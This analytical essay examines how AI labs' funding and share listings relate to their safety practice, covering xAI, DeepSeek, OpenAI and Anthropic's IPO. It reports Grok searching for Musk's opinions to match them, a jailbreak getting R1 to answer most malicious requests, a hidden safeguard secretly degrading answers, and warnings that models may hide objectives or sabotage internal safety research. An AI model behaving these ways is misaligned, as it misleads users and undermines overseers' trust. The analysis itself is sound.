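xAI (2025) wrote that the December version complied with California's new law on frontier AI. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) covers more kinds of risk and makes an acceptable level of risk a precondition for release. That is a firmer rule on paper, but without numbers outsiders can't tell when xAI has broken it.

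### Antisemitic posts and Grok 4

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" and promised a fix. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day without mentioning the episode in its hour-long presentation, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

xAI apologised and blamed the written instructions that it gave Grok, not the underlying model. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) pointed out that this instruction was missing from the set xAI had published. xAI had begun publishing its instructions only two months earlier, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and had promised closer review of such changes.

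Grok 4 also had no system card at launch, despite xAI's promise in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the missing report "reckless". xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI and Google had also published cards late, so lateness alone doesn't set xAI apart.

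Microsoft's assessment is better evidence because the company wanted to sell the model. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft tells customers that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content.

Users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model looked for the company's or Musk's views so that it could match them. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. The behaviour seems to have been accidental, but it also seems unlikely to have occurred at a lab with a less prominent owner.

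### The sexualised images of January 2026

From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

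CNN reported that Musk had recently told staff he was unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator. In the weeks before the scandal, three safety staff had announced that they were leaving. The Washington Post later reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, and that Musk had been pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the three staff may have left for other reasons. Still, the accounts suggest that Musk's preferences weakened the safeguards more than any financial deadline did.

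Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations, and Ireland's data protection authority followed in February. Musk replied that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and described some of the criticism as an excuse for censorship. X first limited image generation on the network to paying users, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

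Outside investors did not obviously restrain xAI, which announced its $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal. The investors may have agreed to the deal earlier, but the round shows that a founder's lab can take on investors without gaining anyone who will object.

The legal consequences continued after the merger. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX warned investors about the "Spicy" setting, which allows more explicit images, while continuing to offer it.

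In June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had left xAI the previous September, sued the company, alleging that it fired him for warning that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported the case. New Mexico then sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, claiming that they had ignored staff warnings about sexual images of children (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on either set of allegations.

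### Fuller safety reports in 2026

xAI's public reporting improved considerably during 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes tests by outside evaluators that focused on catastrophic risks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has 41 pages, compared with six for Grok Code Fast 1. It includes some safety results that were worse than the previous model's, and xAI corrected several figures five days after publishing it. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with further safety upgrades, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

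The August card reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 1.9%, but xAI had changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 71.9% from a year earlier. The card also places Grok 4.6 below xAI's safety thresholds, but xAI's framework doesn't state what they are.

Musk was in charge throughout, so a change of founder can't explain the improvement. California's law took effect in January, the scandal drew regulators' attention, and the company was preparing to go public. Any one of these could have caused it. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, its reviewers still had found nothing linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a release decision.

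### DeepSeek under Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek is a better test of founder funding because it operated without outside money for three years. In 2025 it held back the expected successor to its R1 model because, according to press reports, Liang was not satisfied with its performance and attempts to train it on Huawei's chips had failed. A founder's money can allow a lab to delay a release, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek used this delay for safety testing.

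DeepSeek's published safety work is thin, and it received the same failing grade as xAI from the Future of Life Institute. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a version of R1 with a common method of bypassing safeguards. The model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government sees DeepSeek as a strategic rival, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

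Founder funding explains little of this record, because two other causes are at work:

- Chinese rules require companies to assess public chatbots before launch, with much of the attention on content that the state forbids. They have not required a published framework for catastrophic risks, which may be why Alibaba and Z.ai lacked one too.
- DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Users can run them without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, and the company can't withdraw a model once people have copies. Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral also release models this way. Open release doesn't rule out a safety framework, though, since Meta published one while it was giving away its Llama models.

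DeepSeek eventually needed outside money to compete with other labs. The Information (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the company and prompted its first outside funding round, in June 2026. But most investors got no votes and can't sell their shares for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only China's state-backed AI fund kept its voting rights.

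Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek told investors in July it was suspending a second round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with the United States spread online. Sacra, citing Crunchbase, records that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October. A company that can put off billions of dollars in July and raise more in the autumn is under little pressure from its investors, so they will not be the obvious reason if DeepSeek's safety work stays thin.

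### When Musk stopped paying for OpenAI

OpenAI's early years show what can happen when a founder withdraws. The lab began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others, but it received much less, including $38 million from Musk. Deseret News (2026) dates his donations to 2015–2017, while Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* puts his last contribution in 2020. The dates differ because he stopped his regular donations in 2017 but kept paying rent for OpenAI's offices.

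Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a dispute over his funding. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership and control, and withheld money when the others refused. In an email that September, now part of the court record, Musk made his support conditional: "I will no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment". He wanted the others to commit to staying with a nonprofit, and complained that he was otherwise giving free funding to a start-up. Another donor, Reid Hoffman, helped to cover salaries.

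Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In court, Musk described this as stealing a charity. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken promises to him.

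The sequence fits the prediction that a lab can change quickly when its founder withdraws. But OpenAI would probably have needed investors even if Musk had stayed. His gifts averaged less than $10 million a year, and in December 2018 he told his former colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". His departure seems to have affected the timing and terms of the change more than whether it happened.

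In February 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI was still cautious enough to withhold the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. The longer-term effect was that OpenAI came to depend on investors who expected a return instead of on a few donors.

### Founder or late entrant?

xAI started eight months after ChatGPT came out, so its haste could reflect the need to catch up, whoever was paying. That would explain the missing system card and the late framework fairly well. Mistral, an independent lab that started at about the same time, also has a poor safety record.

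Catching up explains the timing less well. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, when the model was among the best available. A year later, it published the long report on Grok 4.6, which trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on five of the six coding tests in the report. If being behind were the main cause, xAI should have been more careful in 2025 than in 2026, although new laws may have hidden the effect.

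Both xAI's late start and Musk's own views could explain its permissive image generator. A late entrant may attract users by allowing what its rivals forbid, and Musk seems to dislike restrictions for their own sake. But starting late does not force a lab to be permissive, since Safe Superintelligence started a year after xAI and chose to release nothing.

A founder's stated beliefs are a poor guide to how cautious the lab will be. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI since 2014, and he helped fund OpenAI when it was an unusually cautious nonprofit. In March 2023 he both signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and incorporated xAI, which became one of the least cautious frontier labs.

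By late 2026 Musk may have been losing faith in the race. SpaceX was renting out computing power to Anthropic and Google, and he reportedly renamed a staff group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). If xAI stops trying to catch up while Musk still controls it, becoming more careful would suggest that the race better explains its safety record, while staying permissive would point to Musk's priorities.

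## What changes when an independent lab sells shares to the public?

When an independent lab goes public, its valuation changes every trading day instead of every few months. If share prices make managers hurry, the lab should become less careful after its IPO. But an IPO also raises a large sum that the lab never has to repay, which makes a delay easier to afford. In 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares and OpenAI decided to wait, so there is still little evidence on which effect is stronger.

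SpaceX, the owner of xAI, was the first to sell shares to the public. On 12 June it issued its final prospectus, the document that describes an offering to buyers. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, SpaceX raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. The shares rose at first, then fell quickly.

The listing's effect on xAI's safety work is hard to see. In the months after the listing, xAI made its safety framework vaguer but its model cards much fuller. Musk also holds 84% of the votes, so SpaceX is a poor guide to labs whose leaders have less control.

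### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1 and that an IPO might "be a while". A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's documents before the public sees them, and the company can still drop the plan. On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. The IPO could have valued the company at $1 trillion. Ma writes that what had happened to SpaceX was a top consideration in the delay.

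Altman gave a different reason in September. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". He also argued that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could act against its shareholders' interests at a time like this.

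The order of events favours the market explanation for the original delay. By September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company had slowed its work on Astra, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing both labs of acting irresponsibly. Those events may explain why Altman ruled out 2026 completely, but OpenAI was already leaning that way in June, before any of them had happened.

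Altman also had a reason to prefer the safety explanation. Markets were still unsettled in September, partly because of the war with Iran, and OpenAI was about to negotiate a private funding round. Admitting that public investors might not pay enough for its shares would have weakened its position in those talks.

OpenAI could also afford to wait, because private investors were offering money at a valuation above $1 trillion. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety. A better test would come if share prices were high and OpenAI's leaders still thought the dangers were unresolved. If they listed the company then, that would strengthen the case that market conditions explained the 2026 delay.

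### Anthropic goes ahead

On the day Fortune published Altman's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company. Anthropic still went ahead with its IPO, while Altman, who also wanted slower progress, had made the opposite decision about listing. Anthropic (2026) had filed a confidential draft on 1 June. It published its S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, less than ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

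*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and almost all of the money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, and seven companies bought $26 billion of stock privately.

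Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO after fees. That would cover the year's payments with $46 billion left over, before counting its sales or the cash it already had. In the short run, the IPO gave its leaders more room to refuse a release. It also valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a price that depends on years of further growth.

### Who controls the listed company

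Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to vote from the right to a share of its profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
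| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, but Class F shares give them a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute that majority. They lose it only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

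So Anthropic's founders now have some of the power that Musk has at SpaceX and Zuckerberg has at Meta. One difference is that most of the founders have to agree. If they don't, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the matter. Another difference is that the trust, which has no financial stake, picks most of the board.

The trust's power is still indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the directors ignored a serious danger, the trustees could replace four of them, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive. That might work against reckless management over several months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

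Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as also allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The founders and staff would then be the people to watch, whereas critics of the trust's original design feared that outside investors would weaken it. Founders and staff know far more about the models than outside investors do, and many joined because they worried about AI, but they also own a great deal of stock. They could also overrule the trust to make the company more cautious, if the trustees ever chose directors who cared mainly about profit.

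### What Anthropic tells investors about danger

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before its IPO. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says some of its own people share this concern.

Some of the warnings bear directly on safety testing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model that behaved badly inside the company could damage that work or introduce weaknesses into the next model. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result".

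Anthropic adds that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This is an extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and the $117 billion from the IPO would do little to solve it.

Companies have a legal reason to list every danger, because investors who were warned of a danger have a weaker case if they later sue over it. The length of the risk section is therefore poor evidence of how careful Anthropic is. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds more like an ordinary business.

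The warnings also focus on losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic doesn't account for the harm its products could do to everyone else. The filing mentions overreliance on AI only once and doesn't mention the loss of human skills. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than the results. He proposes a second document covering the risks to the public.

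Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

This makes a long, general slowdown unlikely, though Anthropic could still delay one dangerous model, since its safety framework lets it pause when it thinks that appropriate. The S-1 repeats a position Anthropic took in February, when it dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic was unlisted then, so the stock market can't be the original cause of that position.

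### If Anthropic held back a model

Suppose Anthropic finished a powerful model but delayed its release for six months because of safety concerns, and its shares then fell 30% below the IPO price. Shareholders who disagreed with the delay could try to outvote the board, sue it or sell their shares.

Public shareholders would achieve little by voting. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that their votes will usually not change the result. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes a similar warning that replacing directors and managers may be hard. Unhappy shareholders could publicly embarrass the board, but they would win a vote only if the founders were divided or joined them. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters.

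The IPO made it easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Before it, Delaware law required them to hold 2% of the company's shares, worth more than $19 billion at May's $965 billion valuation. Now that the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. At the IPO price that is about 24,000 shares, so many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could qualify.

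Winning the suit would be much harder, because the same law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A delay backed by worrying test results would almost certainly meet that standard. Someone who thought Anthropic had released a model too early could sue on the same terms, but would face the same obstacle.

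Shareholders could have a better case if Anthropic misled them. If it told investors that a model had passed its tests when it hadn't, and the shares fell once the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses under federal securities law. Anthropic warns that people may use its own statements about AI risks against it in court. The threat of lawsuits gives a listed lab a reason to be accurate about safety, though its lawyers may decide that publishing less is the best protection.

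Most unhappy shareholders would sell their shares to other investors, which would take no cash out of Anthropic. The founders' votes also block a hostile takeover, and the money from the IPO lets Anthropic wait before selling more stock. By Stein's reasoning, Anthropic should therefore face less pressure than most listed companies.

A listed lab is most vulnerable to a fall in its share price through its employees. An employee with 10,000 shares would lose $249,000 on paper if the price fell 30% from $83. Some would want extra shares to make up for the loss, and some might leave for a rival. After an IPO, staff can check the price every day. At an unlisted lab, they see a new price only when the lab raises money or arranges a share sale, so a six-month delay might pass without any visible loss.

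Listing also makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, and so to speak up or resign. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much stock employees keep. A founder with voting control can still respond to a falling share price, as Zuckerberg did when he made cuts at Meta after its shares fell in 2022.

According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company is giving 5% of its shares to a new fund for public benefit. Founders who intend to give the money away have less to gain personally from rushing. But a 30% fall in the share price would cut their pledge by almost $34 billion, and they might want to avoid that loss too.

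### The arguments over listing

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written soon after Anthropic's confidential filing, argues that a listed Anthropic would be less able to stop development. On quarterly calls with investors, it argues, a delayed model becomes a missed target, and analysts will treat a cautious launch as a failure to deliver. The essay concludes that Anthropic's safety policy, customers, suppliers and public shareholders could not be relied on to stop the next model. It leaves the trust as the last possibility and looks to the S-1 for an answer.

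The S-1 supports the essay's doubts, since the trustees have no power to decide whether Anthropic trains or releases a model. The essay was less accurate about activist shareholders, who have almost no way to win because of the founders' Class F share. Analysts can still criticise a delay, as they did with Google's slow releases in July, but Anthropic's leaders don't need the analysts' approval to keep their jobs.

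Another critic, the law professor Jesse Fried, thinks that guardians like Anthropic's trustees are too strong. He has compared such arrangements with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board could damage its parent company, Unilever, and was hard for Unilever to remove. He told Fortune (2026) that this was "an ill-considered arrangement". Fried and Reiter (2026) extend the critique to OpenAI and Anthropic.

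Both criticisms can be partly right. The trustees could choose directors who cost shareholders a lot of money and still have no quick way to stop a dangerous release. Formal power may also fail when staff rebel, as it did at OpenAI in 2023 after the board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's employees can leave, and they now also have some votes.

The first argument for listing is that the company keeps the money it raises. Public shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't ask Anthropic for their money back, as OpenAI's October 2024 investors might have done. Popular AI adds that Anthropic's voting structure might protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, though it leaves decisions to a small group.

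Listing also forces a lab to publish its accounts, its main contracts and the names of the people who control it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives a good example of how disclosure can help. In June Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model's answers worse when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival's frontier system. Researchers found a description of the safeguard in the 319-page system card within hours. About a day later, Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users and apologised.

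However, Anthropic published that correction in a system card while it was an unlisted company. Securities rules require a company to disclose what matters to investors, but they don't specifically require it to report how many weeks it spent testing a model. Shareholders might not hear about shortened tests that never led to a loss.

Going public only partly reduced Anthropic's dependence on a few partners. Public investors supplied almost four-fifths of the roughly $120 billion it raised. The rest came from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of these already sold Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. About $12.5 billion of Google and AMD's share purchases replaced financing they had already promised.

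The suppliers' new shares carry no general votes, but their contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these contract rights to influence a release. The rights still matter more to Anthropic's freedom than public shareholders' votes do, because Anthropic can ignore a lost vote of confidence from investors more easily than a bill for computing power.

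### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17% above the IPO price. The next day they fell 8.5%, to $88.91. Amodei had argued at the opening ceremony that the world would be far better off if AI companies were "obsessed with safety", but a speech is weak evidence of what a company will do. No public evidence connects either day's price to a safety decision, or shows that Anthropic changed a model's testing because of its shares.

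Anthropic will not report results from a quarter that ended after its IPO until 2027, so it has yet to face the routine of quarterly reporting that critics worry about most. Researchers also cannot run a standard event study until late 2027, when Anthropic's shares will have a long enough price history. They could use a shorter period, but the early price swings of a newly listed share would make the results unreliable.

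Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI may be more informative. Until OpenAI lists, both are independent labs in the same country, with the same main rivals and models of similar ability, but only Anthropic has a daily share price. If Anthropic began to release models just before its quarterly results, or gave its testers less time than it did in 2026, while OpenAI did neither, that would be the best evidence so far that listing itself weakens caution. If both labs sped up after a rival's launch, the stock market would be a poor explanation.

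## What do outside safety ratings show about funding and safety?

The episodes in earlier sections became public unevenly, through leaks, lawsuits and the labs' own reports. Safety ratings allow a wider comparison, because the raters ask the same questions about every company. In the best-known rating, independent labs and Big Tech divisions have almost the same average, and founder-funded labs score much lower. But the rating covers only nine companies, which differ in much more than their funding.

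### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, from July, uses 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.

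Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They gave each company one letter grade per area and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

| Company | Funding model on 3 June 2026 | Country | Answered the survey | Score | Grade |
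|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | US | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Independent | US | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech | US | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Big Tech | US | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent | China | Yes | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | Big Tech | China | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Founder-funded | US | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Founder-funded | China | No | 0.47 | F |
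| Mistral | Independent | France | No | 0.33 | F |

xAI already belonged to SpaceX on that date, but SpaceX had not yet listed its shares and Musk controlled both companies, so it counts here as founder-funded.

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades because a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28.

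### Scores by funding model

| Funding model | Calculation | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.33) ÷ 4 | 1.54 | 0.33 to 2.66 |
| Big Tech | (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) ÷ 3 | 1.40 | 0.87 to 2.01 |
| Founder-funded | (0.65 + 0.47) ÷ 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.65 |

The independent labs scored on average only 0.14 higher than the Big Tech divisions. The spread among the independent labs is about 17 times that gap, with Anthropic scoring 2.33 higher than Mistral.

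A standard calculation shows how much of the variation in scores goes with the funding model. The nine companies' average is 1.27, and their squared distances from it add up to 5.72. If every company had exactly its group's average score, the sum would be

4 × (1.54 − 1.27)² + 3 × (1.40 − 1.27)² + 2 × (0.56 − 1.27)² = 1.35

Funding model therefore accounts for 24% of the variation (1.35 ÷ 5.72). That is no better than chance, since randomly sorting the companies into groups of four, three and two would account for 25% on average. Dividing them into American and non-American companies accounts for 51%, compared with an average of about 13% for random groups of the same sizes.

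The founder-funded labs' low scores are more suggestive. Both labs are in the bottom three, which would happen by chance only about one time in 12. But the third company is Mistral, an independent lab, and all three started in 2023, so a late start could explain the failing grades just as well as founder funding.

With so few companies, adding or removing one can change the result:

| Companies included | Independent | Big Tech | Founder-funded |
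|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Without Mistral | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Without Anthropic | 1.16 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| With xAI counted as Big Tech | 1.54 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| American companies only | 2.47 | 1.67 | 0.65 |
| Chinese companies only | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Removing Mistral almost quadruples the independent labs' lead, to 0.54. Removing Anthropic instead puts the Big Tech divisions ahead by 0.24.

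The index's best evidence that independent labs are more careful is the comparison among American companies, because it holds the country constant. Anthropic and OpenAI together average 0.80 higher than Google DeepMind and Meta. But both independent labs were also founded with the stated aim of making AI safe, so their lead may come more from that aim than from their investors. In China, the independent lab Z.ai, which has no such history, scored almost the same as Alibaba.

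### Testing and other areas

The overall scores include factors that have little to do with a release decision, such as a company's position on new laws. The next table converts the published letter grades back into numbers and averages them by funding model. These figures are less precise than the overall scores because letter grades hide small differences.

| Area | Independent | Big Tech | Founder-funded |
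|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Current harms | 1.60 | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.43 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Existential safety | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 1.93 | 1.67 | 0.85 |

Risk assessment is the area most relevant to whether companies cut corners, because the reviewers judged tests that companies had carried out, not tests they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, and the two larger groups scored almost the same. The independent labs' small overall lead comes mostly from existential safety and information sharing.

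The reviewers also found the same gaps under every funding model. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the previous edition's poor results on a lack of regulation, which he thinks has let competition override safety. That explanation would apply to all nine companies, however they are funded.

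Another reason the governance grades are a poor test of funding is that they partly measure how companies are set up to deal with investors. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and Anthropic and OpenAI can earn credit there for being public benefit corporations. Counting that credit as evidence that their funding makes them safer would be circular.

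### How scores changed between editions

If funding were the main influence on safety, a company's score should stay fairly steady while its funding stays the same. Three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allow a rough check. The earliest figures below come from the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
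| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st of 7) | 2.67 (1st of 8) | 2.66 (1st of 9) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (7th) | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) |

Meta paid for its AI work from advertising throughout, but its score rose by 0.22 in the latest edition, more than the gap between independent labs and Big Tech divisions. The reviewers credited its more detailed safety framework and noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. Meta also climbed from sixth to fourth place, but it would have come fourth even with its December score, because xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba all lost points.

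xAI's score almost halved, although Musk was in charge both before and after the sale to SpaceX. The scandal over sexualised images probably explains little of the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its grade for governance fell from D to F and its grade for information sharing from C to D, while risk assessment slipped only from D to D-. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey. So the lower score may reflect less openness more than less testing.

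DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved while Liang was still paying for the lab, so the score must depend heavily on something other than funding. Part of the rise may have come from how reviewers treated Chinese law. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that China's rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms an advantage on some indicators.

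Anthropic, by contrast, raised $95 billion in two funding rounds between the December and July editions, and its score moved by 0.01. The money may have made no difference to its safety work. But Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment in those months, so the overall score may be too coarse to reflect important changes.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. These scores predate the end of Anthropic's pause commitment.

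Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent labs, owe much of their advantage to their scores on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, compared with 15% for Meta and 11% for Google DeepMind. On risk analysis, which covers how much danger a company will accept and what triggers a response, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 24.5%, almost the same as the 24% average for Meta and Google DeepMind.

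Other independent labs did badly. Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%, below the 18% that Microsoft and Amazon each scored. Mistral and Z.ai had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit.

Limited knowledge of AI risks explains only part of these low marks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Companies under each funding model could therefore improve their frameworks by copying one another.

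### Ratings of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions to rate what 13 companies disclose, from their training data to the effects of their models. The index measures openness rather than caution, but outsiders need some openness to check a lab's testing. On average across 15 main topics, Anthropic satisfied 52% of the questions, Google 40%, OpenAI 38%, Meta 37%, DeepSeek 33%, Alibaba 29%, Mistral 20% and xAI 17%.

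The type of customer a company sells to predicted these scores much better than its funding did. Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 67%, compared with 31% for the other nine. Two of the four are large listed companies and two are start-ups. Business customers may demand more information before they buy, which would give a company a commercial reason to be open under any funding model.

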